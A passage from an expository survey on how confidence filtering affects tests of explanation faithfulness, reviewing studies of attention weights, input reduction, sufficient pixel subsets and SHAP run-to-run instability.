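If two words have scores of 0.64 and 0.16, their average score is 0.40. Taking square roots ($\alpha = 0.5$) gives 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.60. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $t$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the results in one number.

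After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency with both language models tested. The comprehensiveness results were less reassuring, because random scores still beat attention weights with one of the two models. The correction also doesn't remove the effect of confidence. It lets explanation methods be compared on the same prediction, but the test still measures changes in probability and divides them by the change for a blank input. On one yes-or-no question dataset, one of the models had comprehensiveness scores between 1.6 and 2.4, so partly blanked texts changed its output more than completely blank ones did, even though normalisation treats the change for a blank input as the maximum.

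### What a confidence filter selects

A confidence filter also changes which inputs a test includes, and better scoring cannot undo that. Text length, for example, affects scores. In a two-word review, a random ranking is right half the time. Edin and colleagues suggest that in a long text, a model typically relies on only a few words, so most deletions change nothing and a good explanation's average scores move closer to their ideal values. If confident predictions come from unusually short or long texts, length alone will make their scores differ.

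The mix of classes among confident predictions can also change the score. Suppose average comprehensiveness is 0.6 for spam and 0.1 for ordinary emails, regardless of confidence. The average is 0.35 on a test set with equal numbers of each. If 90% of the most confident predictions are ordinary emails, the average in that subset is 0.15, and explanations appear to be much worse on confident predictions. Reporting scores separately for each class avoids this mistake.

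Correlations weaken when a filter narrows the range of confidence. If confidence and explanation quality have a correlation of $r$ over the full set, and the filter reduces the standard deviation of confidence to a fraction $u$ of its original value, the expected correlation in the subset is

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

If confidence and test score have a straight-line relationship with the same scatter throughout, a correlation of 0.5 between them falls to 0.11 when the standard deviation of confidence shrinks to a fifth of its original value. An evaluator who looked only at predictions with confidence above 0.9 could therefore miss a relationship that is obvious in the full set.

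Keeping only a tenth of the predictions also makes error bars about three times as wide. Florez-Zela compared the two driving datasets within groups of detections that had a similar starting response, which removes most of the effect of detection strength. In the three middle groups, explanations were clearly less faithful in one dataset, by 0.034 to 0.048. In the strongest group, which had only 32 detections from one dataset and 42 from the other, the estimated difference was 0.011, with a 95% interval from -0.013 to 0.034. This interval is too wide to show whether the difference between the datasets disappears at high confidence.

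### Models that ignore the input

Many evaluations also drop wrong predictions. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) kept them in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, because a weak model can be wrong on more than half of the data. They masked the words that an explanation identified as important and counted how often the model changed its answer, both before and after fine-tuning (further training on the task). The table shows the percentage of changed answers for the language model Mistral-7B on e-SNLI and on MedicalBios, where the task is to identify a medical profession from a biography.

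| Words masked | e-SNLI, before | e-SNLI, after | MedicalBios, before | MedicalBios, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest gradients | 0.0 | 50.0 | 30.3 | 15.9 |
| Random | 0.3 | 27.0 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| All | 0.0 | 68.7 | 100.0 | 85.0 |

Before fine-tuning, Mistral-7B got only 31% of the e-SNLI examples right, slightly below chance for three classes. Masking the entire input never changed its answer, so no explanation could have done well on this test. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute the problem to models giving nearly the same answer every time, and suggest that low accuracy explains why earlier studies of language models were inconclusive about faithfulness.

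The underlying problem is that the model's answers don't depend on its input, and low accuracy is more a symptom of this than the cause. If 95% of comments were harmless, a model that labels every comment harmless would be 95% accurate, but masking wouldn't change its predictions. Dropping wrong predictions would hide the problem. If a model always answers "entailment", the remaining examples are all entailments and its accuracy on them is 100%, but its answers still don't depend on the input. Running the model on blank inputs is a better check.

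On MedicalBios, where Mistral-7B was already 90% accurate, fine-tuning roughly halved how often masking words changed the model's answer. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to use more cues, so the unmasked words were often sufficient for it to give the same answer. Higher confidence would have a similar effect, because the model would have to lose more evidence before changing its answer. Before fine-tuning, masking the words with the highest gradients changed 5.5 times as many answers as masking random words. Afterwards, it changed 6 times as many, so the explanations may not have become less faithful.

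## Testing attention as an explanation on confident predictions

People often display attention weights as an explanation without checking them, so attention is an obvious method to test on confident predictions. The dispute over whether the weights explain anything began in 2019 with three papers on text classifiers. None of them split its main results by confidence, although confidence affects what their tests can detect.

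### The 2019 dispute

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) set two conditions for attention to count as a faithful explanation. The weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. The paper's main model was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text in both directions before an attention layer averages the word representations.

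They ranked the words by attention and by gradient, then measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. This is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. On seven classification datasets, the average $\tau$ was between 0.08 and 0.47. For long film reviews it was 0.37, so the rankings agreed on about 69% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. Agreement with occlusion was similarly weak. With a simpler network that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. Much of the disagreement therefore probably arises because the LSTM mixes information between words before the attention layer, as Bastings and Filippova's objection would predict.

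For the second condition, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model fixed and changed only its attention weights. They first shuffled the weights at random, 100 times per text. Then they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

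$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha, \alpha') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \alpha_i \ln\frac{\alpha_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \alpha'_i \ln\frac{\alpha'_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{\alpha_i + \alpha'_i}{2}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. Swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.37. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the model's own was close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the model's attention was on "waste" and its output was 0.01, a 1% probability that the review was positive. Weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" produced the same output.

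Changing the attention weights usually did change the output, however, when the model predicted from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in the notes are very strong evidence of diabetes, so the prediction depends on them.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention weights show which representations matter to the rest of the model, regardless of which words those representations came from. Their classifiers sorted reviews into five or ten ratings and questions into ten topics. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. For example, if the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, setting the first to zero changes the other two to 0.75 and 0.25.

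In 84% to 90% of test examples for LSTM-like models with attention over sentences, neither erasing the highest attention weight nor erasing a random one changed the predicted class. Serrano and Smith then erased weights in order until the class changed. Going from the highest weight down usually took fewer erasures than a random order, but ranking by gradient often took fewer still. In each of the 16 models they tested that mix information between words, the number of examples where the gradient order took fewer erasures was at least 1.6 times the number where the attention order did. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

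*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) raises three objections to Jain and Wallace's argument. A model's attention layer is trained together with the rest of the model, so a search that picks new weights for one review at a time may find weights that no trained model would produce. It is also unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result, because the average long film review has 179 words and the model reduces their weighted representations to a single probability. Finally, finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

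They proposed four tests of their own. The first replaced learned attention with equal weights for all words. On news topics, this barely changed the F1 score, from 0.964 to 0.960. The model hardly needs attention on that dataset, so it can't be used to test whether attention explains predictions. On the diabetes notes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The second test trained the same model from eight random starting points to measure how much attention varies without any attempt to change it. It varied widely for patients without diabetes.

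In the third test, they trained a complete second model to match the first model's outputs while using different attention weights. This was harder than changing the weights for one text at a time, but still possible. On long film reviews, the two models' outputs differed by 0.014 on average, while their attention weights diverged by 0.41. The second model's F1 score was just as good as the first's.

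The last test used the weights in a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. If the weights mark useful words, they should help this network too. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
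| Attention from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Attention from the second model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention helped the simple network more than the weights it learned for itself, while the second model's attention usually hurt its performance. Ordinary training therefore puts information about the words into the weights. This shows that the weights are useful, but not that they are faithful, because the highlighted words could be good evidence for the right answer even if the LSTM depended on other words. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves conclude that researchers looking for one true, faithful explanation should be wary of attention.

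The results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not train such second models to use different attention for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### What saturation does to these tests

Jain and Wallace divided their results by predicted class and by the size of the largest attention weight. Wiegreffe and Pinter also divided theirs by class. Neither division reliably separates confident predictions from unconfident ones, because an unconfident prediction can have a large attention weight and a class can contain both kinds of prediction.

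The results by class show that a confidence filter could change the overall result by changing the mix of classes. The diabetes test set has about four times as many patients without diabetes as with it. If the model is most confident about patients without diabetes, the top tenth of its predictions would mainly be cases where attention did badly. If it is most confident about patients whose notes contain a word that indicates diabetes, attention would look much better.

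Saturation causes a more general problem. Jain and Wallace treated an output as effectively unchanged if it moved by at most 0.01, but a confident prediction can lose a lot of its supporting evidence without its probability moving that far. The table shows how much the log-odds of a two-class prediction can fall within this tolerance.

| Starting confidence | Log-odds | Fall allowed | Share of log-odds |
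| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.11 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.70 | 15% |
| 0.998 | 6.21 | 1.80 | 29% |

At a confidence of 0.998, the new attention weights can remove more than a quarter of the log-odds and still count as giving the same prediction. Suppose a review has two words whose representations would give log-odds of 6.5 and 4.5 on their own, with attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Together they give log-odds of 6.3. Swapping the weights lowers the log-odds by 25%, to 4.7, but the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.991, which is within the tolerance. If each word's log-odds were a fifth as large, the swap would still lower the total by 25%, but the probability would fall from 0.78 to 0.72, well outside the tolerance.

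Both papers illustrate the dispute with examples from the saturated range. In Jain and Wallace's film review, the model was 99% confident, and randomly shuffling its attention changed the output by a median of 0.006. If the confidence was exactly 99%, that is a shift of at least 0.48 in the log-odds, enough to move a prediction of 0.50 to 0.62. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's example, a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", the model was more than 99.8% confident under all three sets of weights they compare.

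Running Jain and Wallace's search only on the most confident predictions would therefore make attention look worse, even if the model depended on it just as much. Setting the tolerance as a share of the log-odds, such as 5%, would remove this bias. The weak correlations between attention and gradients don't need this correction, because saturation doesn't change how the gradients rank when there are two classes.

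Serrano and Smith's test counts the erasures needed to change the predicted class, so it doesn't rely on probabilities. A confident prediction usually needs more erasures under any ranking, so raw counts should not be compared between confidence levels, but two rankings of the same text can be compared. Redundancy is a harder problem. If five sentences each give log-odds of 4, their weighted average is 4 whichever of them remain, so the class cannot change until the last one is erased, and every ranking gets the same score. A test on the most confident predictions could include many such texts and find no difference between attention and random weights, which would not show that attention is a poor explanation.

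### Does the highest weight support the prediction?

Attention weights cannot be negative, so a heatmap shows every highlighted word as a reason for the prediction, even if the word counted against it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) removed the part of the input with the highest weight and checked whether the model's confidence in its answer went up. If it did, the explanation had presented evidence against the answer as evidence for it.

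This happened in 31% of predictions on restaurant and business reviews, 28% on news topics and 40% on questions about images. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, reduced the rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. Other common measures did not detect the problem. Explanations with the wrong direction had much the same sufficiency scores as those with the right one, probably because the scores average over many parts of the input, which hides an error in a single part.

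The test would suit a comparison between confidence levels, because saturation shrinks a change in probability without reversing its direction. It would still need a random baseline. If 90% of the words in a review with a confident prediction support that prediction, a randomly chosen word has the wrong direction 10% of the time. If only 60% do, in a review with an uncertain prediction, a random word has the wrong direction 40% of the time. Attention would need an error rate below 10% in the first case and below 40% in the second.

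### Attention and editors' corrections

Stevens and Su (2020), in *An Investigation of Language Model Interpretability via Sentence Editing*, studied attention and confidence together. They trained BERT to decide whether a sentence from a scientific paper needed editing, using sentences that professional editors had corrected. The corrections show which words the editors objected to. To make sure those words were enough on their own to show that a sentence needed editing, Stevens and Su restricted themselves to 1,321 sentences in which an editor had corrected a spelling mistake and 6,741 from which an editor had deleted words without adding any.

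They added up the attention each word received in BERT's last layer from the token BERT uses to classify the sentence. When the words with the most attention were the ones the editor had changed, BERT was 11.7% more confident on spelling mistakes and 11.9% more confident on deletions. It is unclear whether these are relative increases or percentage points. From a starting confidence of 0.80, a relative increase of 11.7% would give about 0.89, and an increase of 11.7 percentage points would give about 0.92. Both are sizeable because the confidence of a correct answer here can only lie between 0.5 and 1.

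The comparison covers only sentences that BERT correctly marked as needing an edit. It leaves out confident mistakes, and sentences that needed no edit, which have no editor's evidence to compare with. It measures plausibility, because the corrected words are the editors' reasons. Stevens and Su did not remove those words to see whether BERT's answer depended on them. In a separate comparison, attention matched the editors' evidence better than gradient × input did, although Stevens and Su regard gradient × input as more faithful.

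Stevens and Su consider the possibility that some sentences are easy, so BERT both classifies them confidently and finds the mistake. They think it more likely that BERT has learned to judge sentences somewhat as editors do, because its training never rewarded agreement with editors. But this doesn't rule out the simpler explanation, since a glaring misspelling could raise both confidence and attention without any such reward. Comparing sentences of similar difficulty, such as those with equally rare misspellings, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

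Stevens and Su found that the last-layer attention of SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, matched the editors' evidence less well. They suspect that SciBERT has already identified the mistake in earlier layers, and that its later layers direct attention to a separator token that carries no meaning. If so, a heatmap of last-layer attention would not highlight the evidence, however confident the model was.

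### The most confident images

*Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2023) used a confidence filter in two tests of attention. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and passes them through many layers, each with attention between the patches. The paper tested two attention heatmaps. Final-layer attention averages the attention weights in the last layer, while attention rollout multiplies the average attention matrices of all the layers, ignoring the rest of the network.

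They compared these with the built-in explanation of their own design, the B-cos vision transformer. Every component of this model multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on the input, so a single matrix $W(x)$ summarises the whole network:

$$y(x) = W(x)\,x$$

The contribution of input value $x_i$ to the output for class $k$ is then $W(x)_{ki}\,x_i$, and the contributions add up to the output, apart from a constant. Unlike rollout, this decomposition covers the whole network.

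The first test was the grid pointing game, with 250 grids of four images. For each class, the researchers ranked the images by the model's confidence. For each grid, they drew four random classes and took the highest-ranked unused image from each. Because a vision transformer accepts only one image size, they shrank each grid to half its width and height. The model was therefore confident about the full-sized images, but not necessarily about the smaller versions in the grid.

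The built-in explanation scored 2.47 times as high as rollout, the best of the other methods on these models. Attention's heatmap is the same for every class, so attention could only score at chance, as it did in Wang and colleagues' text version of the game. Chance is 0.25 with four images, so the built-in explanation scored about 0.62. The result confirms that attention does not distinguish between classes, but it does not show whether attention works better on confident predictions.

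The second test is more informative. It used the 250 images that each model classified correctly with the highest confidence, out of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The researchers blanked out up to 25% of the pixels, once starting with the most important according to the explanation and once starting with the least important. They divided the model's confidence by its initial value and measured the area between the two resulting curves. A good explanation produces a large area, because confidence falls quickly when the most important pixels go first and slowly when the least important do. The built-in explanation's area was 1.99 times that of rollout, which again came second.

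They give two reasons for using only confident images, which are to save computation and to compare models fairly. A model's stability rose with its confidence, so they argue that testing every model on its most confident images puts each in a "favourable setting". This second reason applies only to comparisons between models, since all the explanation methods within one model were tested on the same images anyway. They report no results for less confident images, so we can't tell whether the filter affected the gap between rollout and the built-in explanation.

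The factor of 1.99 also calls for some caution because Böhle and colleagues designed both the winning explanation and the models on which it won. Rollout approximates these models, whereas the built-in explanation summarizes them exactly by design. Conventional vision transformers have no such exact summary, and on those, final-layer attention did best of all the methods in the perturbation test, ahead of integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and two forms of LRP. So the same kind of test, on equally select images, makes attention look poor next to an exact summary but good next to the usual alternatives.

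The scores for the two kinds of model are harder to compare. The B-cos models give each class a separate probability, while the conventional models use a softmax, so ranking among the 250 most confident images may not mean the same thing for both. Böhle and colleagues also warn that a difference in scores could reflect a difference in the models' stability.

### Accurate models with misleading attention

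Nobody knows for certain which parts of a real text or image a model should use, so Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, built datasets with known evidence. Each example was a set of 250 items, such as images of handwritten digits, and the model saw only a label for the whole set. Under the simplest rule, a set was positive if it contained at least one 3. Under the AND rule, it had to contain both a 3 and a 9, and under the XOR rule, exactly one of them. They also made similar sets from random numbers and from measurements of breast-cancer cells.

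They scored attention by the probability that a randomly chosen important item, such as a 3, had a higher weight than a randomly chosen unimportant one. A perfect score is 1 and chance is 0.5. For each of the nine tasks, they took the five most accurate model designs and trained each 100 times. The table shows the average attention score. It also shows the largest gap between the best and worst scores for a single design, counting only the most accurate tenth of that design's runs. The last two columns give the share of misleading results (a score of about 0.65 or lower) for single models and for attention averaged over 20 models of various designs.

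| Data and rule | Average score | Largest gap among accurate runs | Misleading, single models | Misleading, 20 averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers, simple | 0.75 | 0.74 | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Numbers, AND | 0.59 | 0.69 | 69.3% | 15.3% |
| Numbers, XOR | 0.72 | 0.28 | 42.3% | 0.0% |
| Digits, simple | 0.80 | 0.41 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Digits, AND | 0.69 | 0.42 | 12.3% | 6.0% |
| Digits, XOR | 0.84 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 0.0% |
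| Cells, simple | 0.76 | 0.62 | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Cells, AND | 0.75 | 0.81 | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Cells, XOR | 0.77 | 0.63 | 10.7% | 0.0% |

Every model in the first row was 100% accurate on the validation data, yet attention scores for the same design differed by up to 0.74. Since no score can exceed 1, the lowest score in that design was at most 0.26. That model gave more attention to an unimportant item than to an important one at least 74% of the time.

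Redundancy probably helps explain this. About half the items in a positive set were important under the simple rule, so a model could recognise the set while giving each one little weight. Many of the misleading models spread their attention almost evenly over most items. Similarly, equal weights worked nearly as well as learned ones on Wiegreffe and Pinter's news topics.

Haab and colleagues measured the accuracy of whole models and did not compare confident and unconfident predictions by the same model. Models that classify everything correctly are often very confident too, so a confidence filter might well have kept the misleading heatmaps, but this is a guess without the confidence scores. The results do show that high accuracy does not guarantee informative attention. Training several models and averaging their attention was more reliable than choosing one model for its accuracy, but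 it still failed in 15.3% of cases on the hardest task.

### A 2026 comparison on a vision transformer

Newer methods mostly combine attention with other information. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares several on ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer. GAE multiplies attention weights by their gradients, and TIBAV combines gradients with relevance scores from LRP. LRP-γ and AttnLRP pass relevance back through the whole network. The routing game is the paper's own variant of LRP. The table shows the share of each heatmap that falls on the object and a perturbation score based on the first 20% of pixel removals.

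| Method | Share on the object (high is good) | Perturbation score (low is good) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 |
| GAE | 0.533 | 7.62 |
| TIBAV | 0.615 | 7.60 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 6.64 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| Routing game | 0.711 | 7.48 |

GAE and TIBAV did better than plain gradients on both measures but worse than both standard LRP methods. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the researchers tuned the LRP methods and their own on a small validation set, while GAE and TIBAV had no settings to tune. The routing game put the most attribution on the object but was clearly less faithful than AttnLRP by the perturbation score. A heatmap that outlines the object well is therefore not necessarily the best account of what the model used.

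The scores are averages over 565 images from 50 classes, which the researchers used because the dataset marks the exact outline of each object. These averages cannot show whether GAE and TIBAV come closer to AttnLRP on the images that ViT-B/16 classifies most confidently. Grouping the per-image scores by the model's confidence would show this without generating new explanations.

### What a pass or a failure proves

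If confident predictions are the easiest to explain, failing a test on them is stronger evidence against attention than passing is evidence for it. Suppose, for illustration, that three possibilities are equally likely: attention is reliable on all predictions, only on confident ones, or on none. Suppose also that attention passes the test 90% of the time where it is reliable and 20% of the time, by luck, where it is not. The table shows how a test on the most confident predictions changes the probabilities of the three possibilities.

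| Attention is reliable on | Before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All predictions | 33% | 45% | 10% |
| Confident predictions only | 33% | 45% | 10% |
| No predictions | 33% | 10% | 80% |

If attention fails on confident predictions, it is much less likely to be reliable anywhere. A pass makes it unlikely that attention is useless, but leaves the first two possibilities equally likely, because we would expect a pass under either. Only a test on the remaining predictions can distinguish them. If attention has passed only on the top 10% of predictions, any heatmaps shown to users for the other 90% are untested.

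A failure is only this informative if a reliable explanation would normally pass. If saturation or redundancy makes even reliable attention fail half the time on confident predictions, a failure lowers the probability that attention is reliable on all predictions only from 33% to 28%. Jain and Wallace's film review, which the model classified with 99% confidence, is therefore weaker evidence against attention than it first appears. Before counting a failure against attention, an evaluator should check that some other explanation passes the same test on the same predictions. Serrano and Smith's gradient ranking provides this check, because it changed the class faster in many of the cases where attention was slow.

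Whether attention passes also depends on the standard. In Serrano and Smith's test, it did better than a random order but worse than gradients, so it passes if it only has to beat chance, but not if it has to be the best ranking available. Similarly, rollout came second to the built-in explanation of the B-cos models, but that ranking doesn't show whether rollout's heatmaps were good enough to use.

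Attention could also fail on confident predictions and pass on the rest. That would contradict the assumption that confident predictions are easier, but redundancy could easily cause this result in long, one-sided reviews. Shorter reviews with less repetition would then be a fairer test. If attention still failed on confident predictions with only one or two pieces of evidence, such as a single misspelled word, redundancy would no longer explain the failure.

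## Confident predictions with unstable or misleading explanations

An explanation of a confident prediction can look strange for two reasons. The model may have relied on strange evidence, which the explanation describes correctly, or the explanation method may have misdescribed sensible evidence. Only the second is a fault in the explanation. Deleting most of the input can reveal that a model relies on strange evidence, and rerunning an explanation method on the same model and input can reveal faults in the method.

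### Deleting the unimportant words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, studied the words that an explanation ranks lowest. Their method, input reduction, deletes the word with the lowest gradient-based score, recalculates the scores, and repeats this as long as the model's answer stays the same. They tried several deletion orders to find the shortest input that kept the answer. In tasks with questions about a paragraph or an image, they shortened only the question. In tasks where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, they shortened only the second sentence.

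On average, 2.3 words of each question and 1.5 words of each second sentence remained. The models' confidence fell slightly on two of the tasks and rose on the questions about images. One model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When only the word "did" was left, it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

People could not do the same with the reduced inputs. Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly, and showed one group of people the full inputs and another the reduced inputs. The table shows each group's accuracy in percent (F1 for the questions about a paragraph).

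| Task | Full input | Reduced input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about a paragraph | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Questions about an image | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| Sentence pairs: second follows | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| Sentence pairs: second contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| Sentence pairs: neither | 55.4 | 52.7 |

The last row barely changed, probably because "neither" is the natural answer when the second sentence makes no sense.

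In another example, the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the paragraph described where two teams had practised. The word with the lowest score was "Broncos". Without it, nobody could tell which team the question was about, but the model gave the same answer and its confidence stayed around 0.9. A faithful heatmap of the original question would therefore leave "Broncos" blank. Feng and colleagues argue that this is the model's fault, though a reader would probably blame the heatmap.

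The result for "did" shows that the model can be confident without the evidence a person would need. It doesn't show that the model answered the full question because of that word. A one-word question is unlike anything in the training data, and the model may have just picked the most likely answer from the paragraph.

Input reduction also showed how heatmaps can be misread. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, deleting a single unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. Each score correctly measured the effect of deleting that word alone. But a heatmap appears to show what each word contributes independently, and the effect of "advertisement" depended heavily on which other words were present.

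Feng and colleagues then trained the models further to be unsure about reduced inputs. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed, but questions about a paragraph now averaged 5.0 words after reduction. The Tesla question shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. People's score on the reduced questions about a paragraph rose from 31.7 to 51.6, so the remaining words made more sense to them, though still much less than the full questions did.

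### Confident answers from a few pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, ran a similar experiment on images. They looked for a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels $S$ that keeps the model's confidence above a threshold $\tau$ after they replace all the other pixels with an average value:

$$f_c(x_S) \geq \tau$$

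On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, three networks needed an average of 2.2% to 2.5% of the pixels, or about 25 of 1,024, to reach a confidence of 0.99. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, another network needed about 9% of the pixels to reach 0.90. In a picture of a pizza, these pixels mostly showed the edge of the plate and the table, and in a picture of a traffic light, they showed the sky.

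Carter and colleagues also kept exactly 5% of the pixels in every CIFAR-10 test image. The networks were about as accurate on these fragments as on the whole images (92.5% in both cases for ResNet20), and slightly more confident. Four people who tried to classify such fragments were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With half the pixels, they were right 68.2% of the time. The networks had originally classified all the images in this human test correctly with at least 99% confidence, so the images would have passed a strict confidence filter.

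To check that the fragments contain real patterns, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the fragments alone. A new ResNet20 trained and tested on the selected 5% of pixels was again 92.5% accurate, compared with 50.3% for one that used a random 5%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the network that selected the pixels had seen the whole image, so their positions may reveal its prediction. The accuracy of a ResNet20 trained on pixels that a ResNet18 selected supports this suspicion. It was 94.9%, higher than that of a ResNet20 trained on whole images and close to the ResNet18's own 95.2%.

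An image may also have more than one sufficient subset. A second search method found different pixels, mostly near the edges of the images, that were just as sufficient. Each subset therefore faithfully shows what is enough for the prediction, but not everything the network used. Carter and colleagues' main warning still holds. If a network relies on meaningless pixels, a faithful explanation has to highlight them, and a method designed to highlight sensible objects would mislead its users.

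### A reading test without the questions

Ju and colleagues' experiment with RACE, a reading test with four answer options per question, shows the same problem without a search for special inputs. BERT got 65.7% of the answers right with the questions included. When the questions were deleted, leaving only the document and the answer options, it gave the same answer in 64.0% of cases, usually with a drop in confidence of less than 0.1.

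With the question removed, BERT gave the same answer on 68.4% of the samples it had answered correctly and 55.4% of those it had answered wrongly. It must therefore have been right on at least 45% of the samples without seeing the question, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Dropping wrong predictions would also leave an evaluator with a larger share of samples on which the question made no difference to the answer.

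For these samples, an attribution that gives the question almost no weight could well be faithful, even though human annotators would mark the question as essential. The experiment can't show whether this is true of a given sample, because BERT may have used the question when it was present and relied on other clues only when it was missing. Ju and colleagues also don't separate the samples by BERT's initial confidence, so we don't know whether its most confident answers depended on the question more or less than the rest.

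### Repeated runs of SHAP

In all three experiments, the model caused at least part of the problem. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation method instead, by running it five times on the same trained model and input. The results can differ between runs because SHAP fills in absent features with values from a random sample of the training data (here 100 rows) and usually tries only some of the possible feature combinations.

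They used five types of model and four datasets: two on credit risk, one on income and one on diabetes. Five runs give ten pairs of explanations per input. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of three highest-ranked features in two runs, the distance between them is

$$D = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The distance is 0 if the sets are the same, 0.5 if one feature differs, 0.8 if two differ and 1 if all three do. Hwang and colleagues compared these distances with a randomised baseline. To get it, they took one ranking of the features, shuffled it slightly in two different ways, and measured the average distance between the results. The baseline is a range because it depends on how strong the shuffling is, and they used its lower end as the threshold.

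They called a prediction certain if the model's probability for the target class was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, and uncertain if it was between 0.4 and 0.6. Explanations were generally more stable for certain predictions, which fits the case for a confidence filter. But some of the certain predictions had distances near or above the baseline. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting serious late payment, several types of model had less stable explanations for certain predictions than for uncertain ones.

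A small change in the explanation can be enough to exceed the baseline. On the German Credit dataset, for example, the threshold for the top three features was 0.298, and the smallest distance above zero is 0.5, so a pair of runs exceeded the threshold whenever a single feature in the top three changed. Across all predictions by a Transformer model for tabular data, 24% to 30% of pairs exceeded the baseline on three of the datasets, and 49% did on Give Me Some Credit. A stricter test is whether the top feature changed. It did in 4.4% of pairs on German Credit and 5.9% on the diabetes data, but in 42.9% on Give Me Some Credit.

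Hwang and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from small gaps between feature scores. When the scores are close together, even a slight change between runs can reorder them. In this invented example, the confident prediction's scores change a tenth as much as the uncertain one's, but only the confident prediction's top three features change.

| Feature | Confident, run 1 | Confident, run 2 | Uncertain, run 1 | Uncertain, run 2 |
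| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Age | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Debt | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Open loans | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Confident predictions on Give Me Some Credit may have small SHAP scores because they are usually close to the model's average output. Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output and that average. Only 6.7% of the people in the dataset paid seriously late, so the average is probably close to 0.07. The scores would then add up to only -0.05 for someone with a predicted risk of 0.02, but to 0.43 for someone with a risk of 0.50. However, Hwang and colleagues did not measure the gaps within individual explanations, and they say that their results don't establish class imbalance as the cause.

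Explanations can also be unstable for a confident prediction that is far from the average. For one loan applicant in German Credit, the model predicted a bad credit risk with a probability of 0.94. No two of the five runs had the same top three features, and no feature made the top three in more than three runs. The size of the loan ranked anywhere from first to sixth. This applicant was unusual, since the typical one had three features that stayed in the top three in at least four runs. But a bank that ran SHAP only once could not have distinguished this unstable explanation from a stable one.

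The model and the input were fixed, so a change in the model's reasoning cannot explain these differences. More computation makes them less common. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the random sample from 100 rows to 1,600 lowered the share of pairs with a different top three from 49% to 19%. Replacing the random sample with 100 cluster centres made the runs much more consistent, but the top three then differed from those calculated with the full training data in 78% to 90% of cases, partly because cluster centres change what SHAP calculates. Consistency across runs is therefore not enough to show that the ranking is the intended one.

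Explanations can also change even when the predicted label does not. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) measured how often explanations changed when the input text changed slightly. For BERT, the rate was 0.475 over all cases and 0.471 over cases where the predicted label stayed the same. For the language model Qwen 7B, the rates were 0.147 and 0.125. Unlike Hwang and colleagues' reruns, this test altered the input, so some of the explanation changes may reflect real changes in what the model relied on.

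### Miscalibration and the ranking by confidence

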